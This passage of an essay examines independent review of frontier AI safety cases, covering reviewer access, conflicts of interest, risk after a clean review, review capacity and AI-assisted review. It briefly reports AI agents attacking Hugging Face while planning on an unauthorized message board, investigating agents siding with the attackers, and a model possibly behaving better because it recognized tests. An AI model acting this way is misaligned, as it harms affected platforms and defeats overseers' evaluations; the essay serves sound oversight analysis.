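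Access also differs, because a bounty researcher can test a public website without anyone's help, while an AI reviewer often needs the developer to provide internal models and records. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the assessors' teams and choose which employees they talk to. METR can set its own priorities, but its alignment assessment covers only one large training run, as thezvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

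When only some reviewers can see a training run, a reviewer's record reflects access as well as skill. A mediocre critic with access might immediately notice a flaw that a brilliant critic without access can't find.

Commissioned reviewers also don't race to report first, as bounty hunters do. Two teams can both get credit for reporting the same flaw, and their agreement makes the flaw harder for a developer to dismiss. The race to report first explains part of the concentration in bounty earnings, so a figure such as 39% is not an estimate for AI review, where concentration probably depends more on which reviewers developers invite.

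Finally, AI reviewers depend on very few companies. A bounty researcher who has a dispute with one company can choose among more than 1,900 other programs on HackerOne alone, but only a handful of companies develop frontier AI models. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian describes the worry of an auditor who publishes an unfavorable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

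A reviewer that refuses payment from an AI developer may still need its permission to publish. METR took no money from OpenAI for investigating the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. But METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026), as it had for its evaluation of GPT-5. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report but didn't. The only change Anthropic obtained was less revealing wording for one minor objection.

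### What a clean review is worth

Suppose a safety case has a 30% chance of containing a serious flaw before anyone reviews it, and reviewers never report a flaw that isn't there. If a review catches a fraction d of serious flaws, the chance that one remains after a clean review is

0.3(1-d)/(0.3(1-d) + 0.7)

The five critics in the earlier detection example find a flaw 67% of the time. Of 1,000 such safety cases, 300 have a serious flaw, and the critics catch 201 and miss 99. They give 799 cases a clean review, and 99 of those, or 12%, are flawed. Without their expert, the critics catch only 34% of flaws, and 22% of the cases with a clean review are flawed.

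| Reviewers | Flaws caught | Chance of a flaw after a clean review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 30% |
| The four others without the expert | 34% | 22% |
| The expert alone | 50% | 18% |
| All five | 67% | 12% |
| Two independent groups of five | 89% | 4% |

Losing the one expert nearly doubles the remaining risk, although the public sees a clean review either way. The 30% prior chance is only an assumption. If it were 10%, the remaining risk would be 4% with the expert and 7% without.

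A second group adds much less if it has the same blind spots. Suppose critics with a certain training can't recognize 40% of serious flaws and catch the rest at the usual rates. The chance that a flaw remains is then 20% after a clean review by one group of five, and 17% after a clean review by two groups. Even a thousand critics with this training couldn't bring it below 15%, which is still higher than the chance after a clean review by one group of five without the blind spot.

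METR's main disagreement with Anthropic about Opus 4.6 was over a possible blind spot of this kind. Anthropic had relied heavily on simulated scenarios, and METR thought the model might have behaved better because it recognized them as tests. Adding outside reviewers would not solve this problem if they built similar scenarios.

Pressure on reviewers has a similar effect. If the group of five keeps quiet about a fifth of the flaws it finds because it fears losing access, the chance of a flaw after a clean review rises from 12% to 17%. False alarms also make a clean review weaker evidence. If the group objects to a fifth of the sound cases, fewer sound cases come back clean, and that chance rises from 12% to 15%.

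In practice, reviewers usually find some problems. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but it found significant problems in Anthropic's reasoning. For instance, Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's autonomous abilities was a survey of 16 employees. METR also wrote that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been public for weeks without major incidents, which is evidence that a review completed before release can't use.

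### Review capacity and older systems

The evidence that bounty researchers abandon old programs for new ones is mixed. AI reviewers have a more direct reason to follow launches, because developers often want tests done before a release. Meanwhile, arguments about older models go out of date. DeepMind published its case in May 2025 and applied it to immediate successors of the tested models within four months. Barrett and colleagues published their review in April 2026, long after that period ended. They also note that developers are trying to improve planning and other abilities that could invalidate the case.

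Some safety cases need continued checking even if nobody revises them, because a condition they depend on could fail months after the review. Anthropic meant its Opus 4.6 report to apply to similar later models as long as certain conditions held. METR wanted to add the condition that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, since that developer's safeguards might be weaker than Anthropic's.

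The fewer reviews the available teams can complete, the more goes unexamined. METR sent Anthropic a draft review of the Opus 4.6 report two weeks after receiving the report, while Barrett and colleagues needed about four person-months for one round of review. Apollo's new assignment at OpenAI will take six people four months.

This example uses assumed numbers. Five qualified teams each have 40 weeks a year for reviews, or 200 team-weeks in total. Each year, developers release 30 models and make 30 revisions to the safety cases of older models.

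| Task | Number per year | Weeks each | Team-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review of each new model | 30 | 6 | 180 |
| One review of each revised safety case | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| A second, independent review of each new model | 30 | 6 | 180 |

All three tasks together need 450 team-weeks, more than twice what the teams have. If the teams review every new model first, 20 team-weeks remain, enough to examine only six of the 30 revised safety cases. If one team then spends four months embedded at a single developer, about three team-weeks remain, enough for one revised case.

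Specialists can run out even sooner. Suppose ten of the new models need a biology review and only one team can do it. That team can finish six in its 40 weeks, so four models get no biology review, even if the other teams have time left. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, calls for a large and diverse pool of auditors, with additional expertise for specialized subjects.

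Demand is also likely to grow. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Checking whether a company follows its rules is different from checking whether its safety argument is sound, but both require people who understand AI. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that large audit firms have compliance experience but may know little about frontier AI, while AI evaluators know the technology but may lack compliance experience. Mixed teams would help, but they would take AI specialists away from other reviews.

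### Remedies

Higher pay alone may not attract enough critics. METR has advertised salaries of up to $503,000 and still struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the problem was talent rather than money. METR had about 35 employees at the time.

It is unclear whether Google's higher bounties created new talent or drew it from other programs. The pool of outside AI reviewers grows when someone joins it from a developer, but not when someone moves from Apollo to METR. Hatheway (2026) says in an opinion piece, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the companies that build them. Higher pay could bring some of them into outside review, but Koivula and Tlaie warn that they may still own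 shares in their former employer.

Retainers would let a critic spend months on a safety case without having to find anything, as grants do in bounty programs, but there is little evidence that grants produce more findings. It also matters who pays for AI review. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is directly funding the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

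Anthropic says that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. A reviewer paid from a pooled fund wouldn't lose its income over a critical report. The developer could still refuse access next time, so reviewers would also need a right to access in law or in a long-term contract.

In the earlier calculation, having two independent teams review each case lowers the remaining risk from 12% to 4%, but only if the teams miss different flaws. The second team should therefore use different methods, even if it is somewhat less skilled. In the capacity example, a second review of every new model would take another 180 weeks, so it makes sense only for the riskiest releases. It takes less time to have the members of one team write down their doubts before they talk to one another, as Barrett and colleagues did to avoid groupthink.

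Reserving time for older systems also leaves less time for new ones. If the five teams set aside 40 of their 200 weeks, they can review 13 revised safety cases instead of six, but only 26 of the 30 new models. This is probably worthwhile if the four models they skip differ little from their predecessors. Reviewers of older systems can also check whether anything went wrong after release.

The easiest remedy is to publish reviewers' names and hours. Hours matter because a review that finds no problems in three days is weaker evidence than one that finds none in three months. According to Mother Jones, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack initially had two days at OpenAI, then returned twice, for a total of six days. Names would let readers see conflicts of interest and whether several apparently separate reviews relied on the same person. But critics who hope to work for a developer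 later might be more cautious if their names appear on a review.

Training newcomers would enlarge the pool for longer. In Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, called for a robust talent pipeline. Barrett and colleagues suggest that new reviewers practice on a small safety case that another team has already examined, then compare results. Beginners could do this without an invitation if developers published their cases. But training takes experts' time at first. If each of the five teams spent four weeks a year on it, together they would use all 20 weeks left after reviewing the new models.

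### AI reviewers

AI could relieve the shortage if it can find flaws in safety arguments. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four language models review assurance cases (a category that includes safety cases) from healthcare, the car industry and computing. The models were useful assistants, but they sometimes invented problems or made comments too generic to help. All four are now well behind the best models, which may not share these weaknesses. Yu and colleagues rated whether the reviews were coherent, useful and informative, so the ratings don't show what share of the real flaws the models caught.

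More recent evidence comes from a different task, the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts to read, and METR (2026) says they had to leave much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". Semafor reports that these agents sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents they were investigating. One suggested that a colleague had overstated its concern about an attacker, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which was an unauthorized message board where the attacking agents made their plans.

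This weakness could matter both for reading transcripts and for criticizing arguments, though the tasks differ. A developer writes a safety case to persuade, and a reviewer that adopts the author's point of view will miss flaws. Success at finding software bugs or fixing a model's failures doesn't show that an AI system can criticize a safety case, because a test can often confirm the result in those tasks.

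A better experiment would plant known flaws in realistic safety cases, then count how many flaws people, AI systems and mixed teams catch and how often they object to something sound. This would give an actual value for d in the formula above. METR has advised Anthropic to use several different language models for important automated reviews, ideally with people checking the results, so that the outcome doesn't depend on what one model misses.

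If AI assistance cut the review of a revised safety case from three weeks to one, reviewers could use the 20 spare weeks in the capacity example to review 20 revised cases instead of six. AI assistance would save little time if human reviewers had to redo most of the work.

### A few experts or a wide crowd

Confidentiality is a strong reason to rely on a few experts. For Opus 4.6, METR saw the unredacted report and asked for clarification on more than two dozen points. A company can't have that kind of exchange with thousands of strangers. Safety cases can also be so long that few casual readers would finish them. Yu and colleagues mention that one for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 supporting documents.

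But companies can also withdraw the invitations that experts need. In March 2024, more than 200 AI researchers signed a letter asking companies for a "safe harbor" that would protect people who test AI models responsibly from account bans and legal action. According to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*, they also wanted direct channels for reporting flaws, so they wouldn't have to embarrass companies on social media to get their attention. A wider group of testers may also notice different kinds of flaws, as happened on Wooyun.

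A crowd is most useful when a developer can check its reports quickly. Developers can quickly confirm that a prompt reliably defeats a safeguard, but they can't quickly assess a ten-page objection to a safety case. Bad objections could take even longer to dismiss than the worthless bug reports that curl received, and the experts able to judge them are already in short supply.

The best division of work is therefore probably to let anyone test the safeguards and comment on published safety cases, and to save the experts' time for internal evidence and the most promising objections. Barrett and colleagues raised substantial objections even though they worked mostly from public documents and had little contact with DeepMind. But they spent time working out basic facts that DeepMind could have told them, such as whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google.
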